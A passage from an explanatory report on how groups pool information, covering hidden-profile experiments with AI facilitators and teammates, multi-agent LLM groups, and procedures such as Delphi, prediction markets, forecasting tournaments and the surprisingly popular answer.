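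A group that agrees too early can ask someone to play devil's advocate and argue against its choice. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that teams that did this made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the facts each member has more strongly favor the wrong option.

### Why the decisive facts have so little effect

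Facts that several people know are more likely to come up, even if nobody is biased. Suppose each member of the city group has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all five know has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). On average, the group would mention only 1.5 of the five advantages of Eldoron that each appear on only one member's list. If Pink added up the facts mentioned and those on Pink's own list, Eldoron would average 2.5 points and Myloria 2.9. If members instead had a 60% chance of mentioning each fact, the averages would be 4.0 and 2.6, and Pink would usually switch to Eldoron.

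Real groups show the same pattern. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (2025), Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues recorded teams of three students choosing an airline pilot. Teams without AI mentioned 58% of the facts all three members had, but 39% of those that only one member had.

People also tend to bring up facts that support their first preference. In a 2003 study, Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people discount facts that count against it. A group may then compare preferences, look for a majority, and decide before anyone mentions the decisive facts.

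Finally, people trust a fact more if someone else confirms it. When Blue mentions Myloria's nightlife, the other four can confirm it because they have read the same thing, but nobody can confirm what Orange says about Eldoron's public transport. Some caution is reasonable in ordinary life, since the only person reporting something may be mistaken. In a hidden profile, however, it leads the group to discount the facts it most needs.

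These causes call for different remedies. Longer discussion or better questions can get more facts mentioned, but people may still give those facts too little weight. In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) therefore distinguish discussing information from processing it, and argue that either can be too superficial or too biased.

Asking questions seems to matter. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led teams of three followers through hidden profile puzzles. The leader gathered the facts and gave the final answer. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles, compared with 10% for leaders one standard deviation below average. With both human and AI followers, better leaders asked more questions but did not write more words.

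### An AI facilitator that gets people to speak

Alsobay and colleagues tested whether a facilitator could bring out more of the facts about the cities. They randomly assigned 281 groups to get no help, a written reminder to share information, a sixth person as facilitator, or OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as facilitator. The facilitators knew nothing about the cities. Their job was to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted about every 90 seconds during the ten-minute text discussion and also replied when someone addressed it.

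| Help | Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | Groups in which every member added a fact | Groups whose mentioned facts favoured Eldoron | Groups that chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Written reminder | 1.3 | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o facilitator | 2.9 | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Only GPT-4o produced a statistically significant increase in the number of facts mentioned, a fairly large one of 0.61 standard deviations. The increase came from the quietest members, while the most active ones contributed about as much as before. GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, who had no special training. Some participants liked these prompts, but others felt singled out.

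Yet the groups with GPT-4o did not make better decisions. The differences in the last column of the table are small enough to be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of GPT-4o, compared with no help, runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

One reason is that the extra facts hardly changed which city the evidence favoured. GPT-4o encouraged groups to cover the three cities more evenly, so some of the extra facts were about Myloria and Cragnio. When added up, the facts that groups mentioned favoured Eldoron in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of those with no help.

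Groups also failed to act on what they had heard. Of the GPT-4o groups, 63% mentioned facts that favoured Eldoron but only 23% chose it, so at least 40% mentioned such facts and still chose another city. Points for Myloria seemed to count for more. Each additional point for Eldoron was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of choosing it over Myloria, while each additional point for Myloria was associated with about half the odds. We would expect this if people were defending their first preference, but the correlation doesn't prove that they were.

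Some of these groups may have had good reasons for their choice. Participants were asked to use reasonable criteria, so they could care more about the weather than about public transport, and everyone received the same fee whatever their group chose. Alsobay and colleagues also didn't test any groups whose members each started with all 30 facts, so it is unclear how many people would prefer Eldoron if they knew everything.

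### An AI member that has facts of its own

Zercher and colleagues gave an AI system facts to contribute. Their 81 teams chose among four pilots, each with ten attributes. The best pilot had seven good attributes and three bad, while the others each had four good and six bad. Participants memorised their share of the facts for ten minutes, then talked face to face for up to half an hour. Some teams could also type questions to "Alex", a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that the researchers introduced as a team member.

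In one arrangement, Alex joined three people and had all 40 facts. In another, it replaced the third person and had only that person's facts. The teams didn't know how many of the facts Alex had.

| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with one member's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| People in each team | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Facts held in common that the team mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
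| Facts held by one member that the team mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that chose the best pilot | 28% | 68% | 29% |

An AI member with all the facts made a large difference, but one with only some of the facts made almost none, although both led the team to mention more of the unshared facts. Random guessing among the four candidates would have been right 25% of the time.

Teams with the partly informed AI discussed its unshared facts at length but didn't benefit from them. Eight of these teams chose correctly, and each included someone who had favoured the best pilot before the discussion. If the AI's facts had changed people's minds, some teams without such a person should also have chosen correctly. Zercher and colleagues suggest that people distrusted facts that nobody else could confirm. Participants did rate this AI slightly less trustworthy than the fully informed one (3.2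 versus 3.5 out of 5).

But the partly informed AI also recommended a wrong candidate, because the facts it had favoured that candidate. Teams had good reason to reject the recommendation, and 59% did, but they mistakenly discounted the AI's facts as well. An AI system that listed its facts without recommending anyone might have been more useful, though the experiment didn't test this.

The fully informed AI had no hidden profile to solve, because the researchers had put every fact in its instructions. It could compare the candidates and recommend the best one. The people on the team then had to decide whether to trust its advice, which is easier than finding out what each of them knows. They could confirm its claims, since every fact it mentioned was on at least one person's list. It could also remind them of facts they had memorised and then forgotten.

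Of the 22 teams that got the fully informed AI to list all its facts, 18 chose correctly, compared with only one of the six teams that didn't. This suggests that seeing the facts helped, not just hearing the recommendation. But the teams decided what to ask, and those that asked for everything may have been more careful in other ways.

An organisation could perhaps set up such an AI member if the relevant facts are in files that no one person has time to read. It could instead give everyone a summary of those files, but Zercher and colleagues did not compare the two approaches. If the facts exist only in people's heads, somebody still has to draw them out, and an AI member starts with no more access to what others know than anyone else has.

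The two experiments show that getting more facts mentioned is not enough to improve a team's decisions. GPT-4o and the partly informed AI both got more facts mentioned, but neither improved decisions. The only arrangement that improved decisions also gave the team a recommendation based on all the evidence.

### Helping people use the facts

A newer experiment suggests that an AI facilitator can improve decisions without knowing the facts itself. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose among three candidates for a university post. The facilitator was GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, which didn't know the candidates' ratings. After each new message, it judged whether a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's-advocate argument would help, and intervened only if one seemed useful enough.

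Without help, 33% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate. With GPT-5 as a facilitator, 57% did, both when one facilitator wrote to the whole group and when each member had a private one.

With the shared facilitator, groups mentioned an average of 2.3 facts that only one member had known about the best candidate, up from 1.7. With private facilitators, the average was 1.9, not a significant increase, yet these groups were just as accurate as those with the shared facilitator. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to have come from how groups used the facts.

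A breakdown of the results supports this. Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group had seen enough facts by the end to identify the best candidate. At least two members had seen enough in 39% of groups, both with and without AI help. The groups with AI help did better whether or not at least two of their members had seen enough.

| Members who had seen enough to identify the best candidate | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
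|---|---|---|
| None or one | 21% (6 of 28 groups) | 45% (25 of 56) |
| Two or three | 50% (9 of 18) | 75% (27 of 36) |

However, a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some groups without help may have been counted as wrong even though two members voted for the best candidate. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the AI settling disagreements.

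GPT-5 also had an easier problem than GPT-4o did in the city experiment. Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so every group included someone with reason to prefer the right one. This kind of disagreement helped most in Schulz-Hardt's experiment. In the city groups, everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong answer. Córdova and colleagues also told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and offered a bonus for choosing that candidate unanimously. Once the ratings were in the chat, members could prove the answer by counting, much as people can prove the answer to Wason's card puzzle.

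GPT-5's instructions also listed which kinds of information each person had. For example, one member's private criteria were mentorship and teaching, so GPT-5 could direct questions about them to that person. Members of real groups often don't know who knows what. Nobody has tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same task with the same instructions, so it is not clear how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

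### When every member is an AI model

Groups of language models also overlook unshared facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 hidden profile tasks. In one task, four AI agents must choose where to send evacuees. One agent is told that the river level is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, so neither agent has an obvious reason to mention its fact.

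On average, groups of agents chose correctly 30% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 81% of the time. Models that did well with all the facts did not reliably do well in groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group score, at 67%, but several versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than much smaller models. Developers have since released stronger models, but judging by these results, greater ability alone may not solve the problem.

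For these agents, the main obstacle was that facts went unmentioned. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made each agent state everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Merely instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information helped much less, raising accuracy from 23% to 47% on three tasks.

The way Li and colleagues chose their tasks may exaggerate this result. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and seldom solved without them. This ruled out most tasks in which the facts were hard to weigh.

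People would probably gain less from full disclosure. Li and colleagues also tested human participants on three of the tasks. Only 60% of those who started with all the facts chose correctly, compared with 39% of those who discussed a hidden profile.

AI agents can become more accurate as a group without sharing everything they know. Li and colleagues tested two rounds of discussion in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 80%, although the researchers never told the agents that they had different facts.

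## Which procedures draw the most accurate belief out of a group?

The AI agents did much better once the researchers told them what to share before voting. Organisations also use such procedures with people.

### The Delphi method

In a Delphi exercise, people answer a questionnaire alone and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, sometimes with the reasons people gave, and everyone answers again. After two or more rounds, the facilitator usually takes the median or mean of the final answers as the group's judgement.

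Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains which failure each feature is meant to prevent. Anonymity reduces the influence of members who dominate discussion, since they may not be the most knowledgeable. Written summaries filter out irrelevant discussion. Taking the median of the members' answers reduces the pressure to conform, because the group can produce an answer without everyone having to agree.

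Dalkey's own experiments gave Delphi only modest support. In one, two groups of five answered 20 factual questions, alternating between discussion and four rounds of Delphi. The Delphi median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus on 7, a gap that chance could easily explain. In another, 23 people answered 20 questions. One round of feedback made their median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. Discussion in groups of two or three then improved nine answers and worsened eight.

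Later studies mostly favoured Delphi. Rowe and Wright's review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) found that it outperformed simply pooling individual answers in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. It outperformed ordinary discussion in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

*Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) reports an experiment in which 227 students in 44 groups estimated percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. Members of nominal groups answer alone, talk, and then answer alone again. On average, Delphi groups missed by 5.6 percentage points, nominal groups by 5.9, prediction markets by 7.1, and ordinary meetings by 7.2. These differences were not statistically significant, but Delphi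 was the only structured method that significantly beat the average of its members' initial estimates.

Delphi makes answers converge whether or not they are right. In Dalkey's data, agreement was a weak sign of accuracy even before any feedback, with a correlation of only 0.26 between the spread of a group's answers and the error of its median.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people bet on an outcome. Suppose a share pays $1 if a delivery arrives on time and nothing if it is late. Someone who thinks the delivery has a 70% chance of being on time expects to profit by buying shares for less than 70 cents, and her purchases push the price up. People who think the price is too high sell, which pushes it down. The price therefore works as a running estimate of the probability, and anyone with evidence that it is wrong has a reason to trade.

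In a small group, a trader may find nobody to trade with, so some markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and adjusts its price after each trade. Under a rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson, a trader who moves the price from p to q receives b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not. A negative amount is a loss. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b makes the price harder to move.

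Suppose b is $100, the price starts at 50%, and Asha has evidence that puts the chance of an on-time delivery at 70%.

| Asha moves the price to | Her gain if the delivery is on time | Her loss if it is late | Her expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $18.23 | $22.31 | $6.07 |
| 70% | $33.65 | $51.08 | $8.23 |
| 80% | $47.00 | $91.63 | $5.41 |

She does best by moving the price to exactly what she believes, so the rule rewards honesty, as the Brier score does. If Ben then arrives with separate evidence of equal strength, he should start from 70% and move the price to 84%. The sponsor pays for this information but can never lose more than $69, however many people trade.

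Ben needs to know whether his evidence is separate from Asha's. If they both read the same email from the supplier, he should leave the price at 70%. This is hard to judge because traders see prices rather than reasons. Some markets let people post comments, but *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) warns that a comment may be disinformation, since traders are competitors.

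The best-known evidence for markets comes from US presidential elections. Graefe and Armstrong cite a study comparing the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from 1988 to 2004, in which the markets were closer to the result 74% of the time. The advantage disappeared when other researchers averaged the polls and corrected for their tendency to exaggerate leads.

Markets may have done poorly in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment because nobody had special knowledge for the price to reflect. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports that markets seemed most valuable when several members had valid information, and that they matched Delphi in a field experiment on long-term forecasts. Students also found trading the hardest of the four methods to take part in.

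### Forecasting tournaments

A prediction poll asks people directly for probabilities and scores their answers once the outcome is known. The largest test began in 2011, when IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored a tournament among five university-based groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, ran during the tournament's first two years.

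The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average the available estimates and avoid overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning online, and received advice on how to do this well. For the second year, the researchers placed the 60 best forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in five elite teams.

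The table shows average second-year scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, on which always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives a score of 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
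| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first year, some people worked alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed. They were more accurate than people who saw no one else's forecasts and less accurate than people in teams. This fits the earlier evidence that exchanging numbers can help, though less than exchanging reasons can. But these scores measure individual accuracy. A method that improves individuals could still make their errors more alike, so the scores don't show which group's forecasts would give the most accurate average.

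The superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, which suggests that their first-year success was not merely luck. It is harder to say what made them so good. The researchers selected them for their results, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams, so their lead reflects some mixture of ability, effort and good colleagues.

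### How much of the gain came from less noise

Satopää and colleagues applied their model of bias, information and noise to all four years of the tournament. They calculated how much the average Brier score would change if one group of forecasters had the other's level of noise, bias or information. The result depends on the order in which the three components are changed, so they averaged over all six possible orders. The table covers forecasts made 30 days before each question closed.

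| Comparison | Total reduction in Brier score | From less noise | From less bias | From more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 7.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Training teams | 12.2% | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 14.0% | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 17.9% | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecaster teams instead of regular trained teams | 33.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

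Noise reduction accounts for more than 80% of the accuracy gain from training and about half of the gain from teamwork and from selecting the best forecasters. The training was meant to correct biases such as overconfidence. But the model classifies overconfidence as noise, because random scatter also makes forecasts too extreme. Some of the noise reduction may therefore be a reduction in overconfidence.

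These results matter most to someone who relies on a few forecasters. Averaging a large crowd already removes much of the noise, so training might improve the crowd's average less than it improves each individual's score. Teamwork may still help a large crowd, because it also reduced bias and added information.

About ten days before questions closed, the superforecasters became more biased than regular teams, with forecasts too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were competing for first place. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% will score slightly better 95% of the time, and much worse when the event happens. On the usual Brier scale, this worsens the expected score only from 0.0475 to 0.0495, while improving the forecaster's chance of topping the leaderboard.

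### Markets against polls

The tournament also compared markets with polls. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But team polls beat the markets when the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

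A market has clear advantages over a simple average, which counts a forecast from two months ago as much as one from this morning, and a novice as much as an expert. Traders can respond to news at once, and those who have done well have more to stake. The statistical adjustments gave the polls similar advantages. The teams had up to 15 members. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes that the comparison excluded the superforecasters, so they were not the reason the polls did better.

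An organisation can combine markets and polls. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, combined market prices with the probabilities that traders reported when asked. The combination was significantly more accurate than prices alone, so the traders knew things that their trades had not fully conveyed.

### Extremising

The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm also extremised its forecasts, meaning it pushed the average further from 50%. Suppose Asha and Ben both start at 50%, and each gets a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they multiply the odds by 49/9, which gives a probability of 84%. But their forecasts average 70%, because each person has counted only half the evidence.

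The usual correction raises the odds of the average forecast to some power. A power of 2 turns 70% into 84%, which is right if two people each reached 70% from separate evidence. With ten such people, the right power would be 10 and the corrected forecast would exceed 99.9%.

But if Asha and Ben have read the same report, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and 70% is already correct. Moving to 84% counts the report twice, as the committee members did with their newspaper article. The expected Brier score then worsens by 0.021, the same amount it would have improved by if their evidence had been separate. If half of all such pairs have separate evidence and half share it, the best forecast is about 77%. In practice, forecasters' evidence partly overlaps, so analysts choose the power that would have worked best on past questions.

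Pushing the average forecast away from 50% is also wrong if people's estimates did not start at 50%. Suppose an event of this kind happens 10% of the time, and two people each have separate evidence that raises their estimate to 30%. Their combined evidence supports 62%. Squaring the odds of their average would lower the forecast to 16%, because the formula counts any figure below 50% as evidence against the event.

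### The surprisingly popular answer

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but most people asked whether it is Philadelphia say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. A majority vote therefore gets the question wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The group then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

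To see why this can work, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these percentages but not which case is real, and they start out thinking the two are equally likely. Someone who leans yes then expects 78% of others to say yes, and someone who leans no expects 66%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes, while the average prediction is 73%. "No" therefore gets 40% of the votes instead of the expected 27%, and wins. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes, which is more than anyone predicted, and "yes" would win.

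The method uses the fact that people who know the right answer often also know that others will get it wrong. It does not need anyone's track record. Prelec and colleagues tested it on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. According to MIT, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, fails when people predict others' answers badly. If 60% of a group wrongly say yes, but those who say no think the answer is obvious and expect only 20% to say yes, the average prediction for yes may fall to 55%. Yes is then more popular than predicted, so the group gets the question wrong. The method can also overturn a correct majority. If 90% give the right answer to an easy question but everyone expected 97%, the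 wrong answer is more popular than predicted, so the method picks it.

The method also cannot find knowledge that nobody has. If a team of doctors has seen only one misleading test, their predictions won't show that the test was wrong. Asking for predictions becomes impractical when there are many possible answers. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that extending the method directly to rankings would require a prediction for every possible order, and five options can be ranked in 120 ways.

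### What each procedure needs

| Procedure | What people must provide | Must the answer become known? | Does it need past results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answers in several rounds, preferably with reasons | No | No |
| Prediction market | Trades, with money or status at stake | Yes, to settle the bets | No |
| Weighted forecasting poll | Probabilities, updated as news arrives | Yes, to score forecasters | Yes, for each forecaster |
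| Extremised average | Probabilities | No | Yes, to decide how far to push |
| Surprisingly popular answer | An answer and a prediction of others' answers | No | No |

Weighted polls have the strongest results in this comparison, but they rely on records of each forecaster's past accuracy, so they suit organisations that ask many similar questions and soon learn the answers. Those records must also predict future accuracy, for both people and AI systems. A manager with a single question about next year's sales has no such records, but might use Delphi instead. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, describe it as relatively simple and cheap, and suitable for almost any estimate or decision.

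Some questions never get a confirmed answer, such as who deserved a prize or what caused a historical event. A market cannot settle bets on them, and nobody can score the forecasters. Prelec and colleagues argue that their method still applies to these questions, but nobody can check whether it worked.

The choice of procedure also depends on whether members need to hear each other's reasons. Asha, Ben and Carla's forecasts averaged an 80% chance of on-time delivery. Extremising that average by squaring the odds would have made it worse, raising it to 94%. A Delphi exercise would probably have helped them only if it circulated their reasons as well as their estimates.

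## Are some teams better at thinking together, and what does an AI teammate change?

Procedures such as Delphi can improve many groups' answers. But some teams may do better than others whatever procedure they use, much as some people do well on most mental tests. Researchers disagree about whether teams have such a general ability. They agree more that a team benefits when its members know who knows what and share an understanding of their task. An AI teammate can affect both.

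### Do groups have a general ability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, *g*, which they treat as general intelligence. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor, now called *c*, in groups.

Woolley and colleagues gave 40 groups of three people five tasks: brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral reasoning, planning a shopping trip and typing. In a second study, 152 groups of two to five people did ten tasks. According to Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, Woolley and colleagues required a general factor to account for 30–50% of the variance in scores and at least twice as much as the next factor, and the members' average intelligence could not explain it away. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second.

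These figures are less impressive than they look. If every pair of five tasks had a correlation of 0.3, the first factor would account for (1 + 4 × 0.3)/5 = 44% of the variance. Even if the five tasks were uncorrelated, the first factor would account for at least 20%.

But *c* also predicted how groups did on a further task. It correlated at 0.52 with performance at computerised draughts in the first study, and at 0.28 with performance on an architectural design task in the second. The members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18 with performance on each task.

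Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were good at reading emotions, took more equal turns in conversation and included more women. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) notes that women's better emotion reading fully accounted for the link between including more women and scoring higher. Woolley and colleagues measured emotion reading with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person pictured is thinking or feeling.

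### Objections and a reply

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six samples in 2017 and concluded that the data did not support a general factor explaining much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. The size of the factor is open to dispute. Rowe and colleagues used a stricter calculation, averaging the share of each task's variance that *c* accounts for, and got 30% across eight samples and only 22% in Woolley's second study. Some statisticians recommend at least 50%, but the figure for a test of individual intelligence was also only 30%, so *g* would fall short of this standard too.

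Also in 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta explained the correlations more simply, arguing that smart groups consist of smart people. In three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups' scores. Neither equal turn-taking nor the number of women predicted a group's score.

Rowe and colleagues found that Woolley and her collaborators had succeeded in every attempt to reproduce *c*, while every attempt by other researchers had at least partly failed. For example, Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis tested 86 online groups and found that only half of the correlations between tasks were positive. Their first factor still accounted for 42% of the variance, but with only three tasks, the first factor must account for at least a third.

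Rowe and colleagues also combined the results on how well *c* predicts performance on other tasks. The average correlation was 0.26, so *c* explained about 7% of the variance. For members' average intelligence, the correlation was only 0.06, though earlier and broader reviews had found about 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, replied with a much larger dataset of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They found strong support for a general factor that predicts a group's performance on other tasks. How well members worked together was about twice as important as their individual skill in predicting a group's score on that factor. Woolley and Thomas Malone, two of the 2010 researchers, co-wrote the paper, so it addresses doubts about sample size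 more than doubts about independent replication.

The proposed causes are less certain than the factor itself. *High-performing teams* (2024) found that group scores were not significantly linked to turn-taking, scores on the eyes test or the share of women, but groups with more conscientious members tended to do better.

It is also unclear what the eyes test measures. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014) reports that the test predicted group performance just as well when members communicated only by text and could not see each other's eyes. The test may therefore measure a general ability to work out what others are thinking. It may also partly measure intelligence, since Bates and Gupta found that test scores and intelligence were related.

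There is good evidence that groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others. In the 12 samples that Rowe and colleagues examined, 163 of the 171 correlations were positive. Researchers still dispute whether this reflects a property of the group or the abilities of its members. Either way, *c* is a poor guide to how accurate a group's beliefs will be. It accounted for only about 10% of the variance in scores on an estimation task, and 9% and 14% on judgement tasks. A manager who wants a team to forecast sales would probably learn more from each team's past forecasts.

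### Knowing who knows what

In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term *transactive memory* for a system in which people rely on each other to remember different things. For example, if everyone on a team knows that their colleague Carla knows the supplier's stock levels, the others don't need to know them too.

In a 1995 experiment by Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote, groups of three students learned to assemble a radio, either together or separately. The groups that trained together made fewer mistakes later. In a follow-up, people who trained in one group and then worked in another lost this advantage. They had practised working in a group, but they didn't know who in the new group was good at which part of the job.

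Transactive memory can make a team's beliefs more accurate because members know whom to ask and whose answer to trust. Suppose Asha's estimates of delivery times have an error variance of 1 and Ben's have 4, with no bias and unrelated errors. A simple average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than Asha's estimate alone. If the team knows that Asha is the expert and gives her estimate 80% of the weight, the variance falls to 0.8. If it mistakes Ben for the expert and gives his estimate 80% instead, the variance rises to 2.6.

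This also applies to AI teammates. The teams in Zercher and colleagues' study did not know how many facts their AI member had, so they could not tell how much weight to give its recommendation.

### A shared picture of the task

Members of a team have a *shared mental model* if they have a similar understanding of the task and how they will handle it. This helps them interpret new information. If Carla says a supplier has no stock of a part, a colleague who knows that the supplier's only factory for it is closed will see at once that the part will be late, but one who thinks another factory could make it will not.

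A team can also share a mistaken mental model, and its members will then misread new evidence in the same way. In a 2006 study by Bryan Edwards and colleagues, pairs learned a complex video game, and the accuracy of their mental models predicted their performance better than their similarity did. So a questionnaire that measures whether teammates agree about strategy cannot show whether they understand the task correctly.

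### How an AI system's words spread

An AI system can influence how people talk to each other even after they stop using it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) asked 97 people to answer five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They told the model to give some participants warm, empathetic suggestions and others formal ones. Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version the participant had used.

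People who have worked on the same complaints will use many of the same words, whatever the AI's style. To account for this, Riedl and colleagues counted how many words in each spoken remark matched words the AI had shown the speaker, and how many matched words it had shown someone who had used the other version. The averages were 3.00 and 2.79, so the AI's style added about one matching word to every five remarks. The effect was small, and the interviewer was not a teammate.

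In the second experiment, 20 teams (69 people in total) spent 40 minutes working out which treasure chests carried a curse. A voice assistant played prerecorded messages at fixed intervals, so no live AI model was involved. Half the teams heard a synthetic voice and half heard an actor. Within each half, some teams got useful hints and others got misleading or irrelevant ones.

Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, and often adopted its names for things. Teams that got unhelpful messages resisted its terms for the main parts of the puzzle but still picked up its words for minor ones. This happened even though 77% of participants did not consider the assistant part of the team. By directing everyone's attention, an assistant could help a team notice a decisive clue or cause all its members to miss it.

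The assistant's effect on shared mental models was less clear. Among teams that got unhelpful messages, those that heard the synthetic voice agreed more about strategy than those that heard the actor's voice. They also showed stronger signs of unity, perhaps because an obviously artificial voice was easier to treat as an outsider.

But each combination of voice and message had only five teams, and every team had an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether an assistant improves or weakens a team's shared understanding overall. Riedl and colleagues think written instructions would probably spread their wording in a similar way.

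### An AI teammate that talks too much

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon and colleagues, 2026) compares student teams that included an AI system with all-human ones. Graffius (2026) describes the experiment and its limits in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Sixteen teams had two students and an AI system, and 17 had three students. Each team had an 18-minute text discussion of a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue.

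The AI teammate talked the most but added the least new information. Students in teams with the AI responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status than students in all-human teams. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the conversation.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model that is much less capable than some newer ones. How much it talked may have depended on its instructions as well as its ability. The teams with AI had only two people instead of three, which could also change how people respond to each other. The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so they could not show that its dominance made students feel less valued. The study also had no strong measure of how good the teams' decisions were, so it is unclear whether feeling less valued made the teams less accurate.

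An earlier and larger experiment from the same laboratory found only part of this pattern. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) compared 37 teams of two students and OpenAI's GPT-4 with 37 teams of three students. The teams ranked 15 objects by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a cold wilderness. Although instructed to keep its replies short, GPT-4 wrote messages that were about three times as long as the students' and contained less new information. But students who worked with GPT-4 were no less responsive than those in all-human teams, and they used more social language.

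Other experiments also give mixed results:

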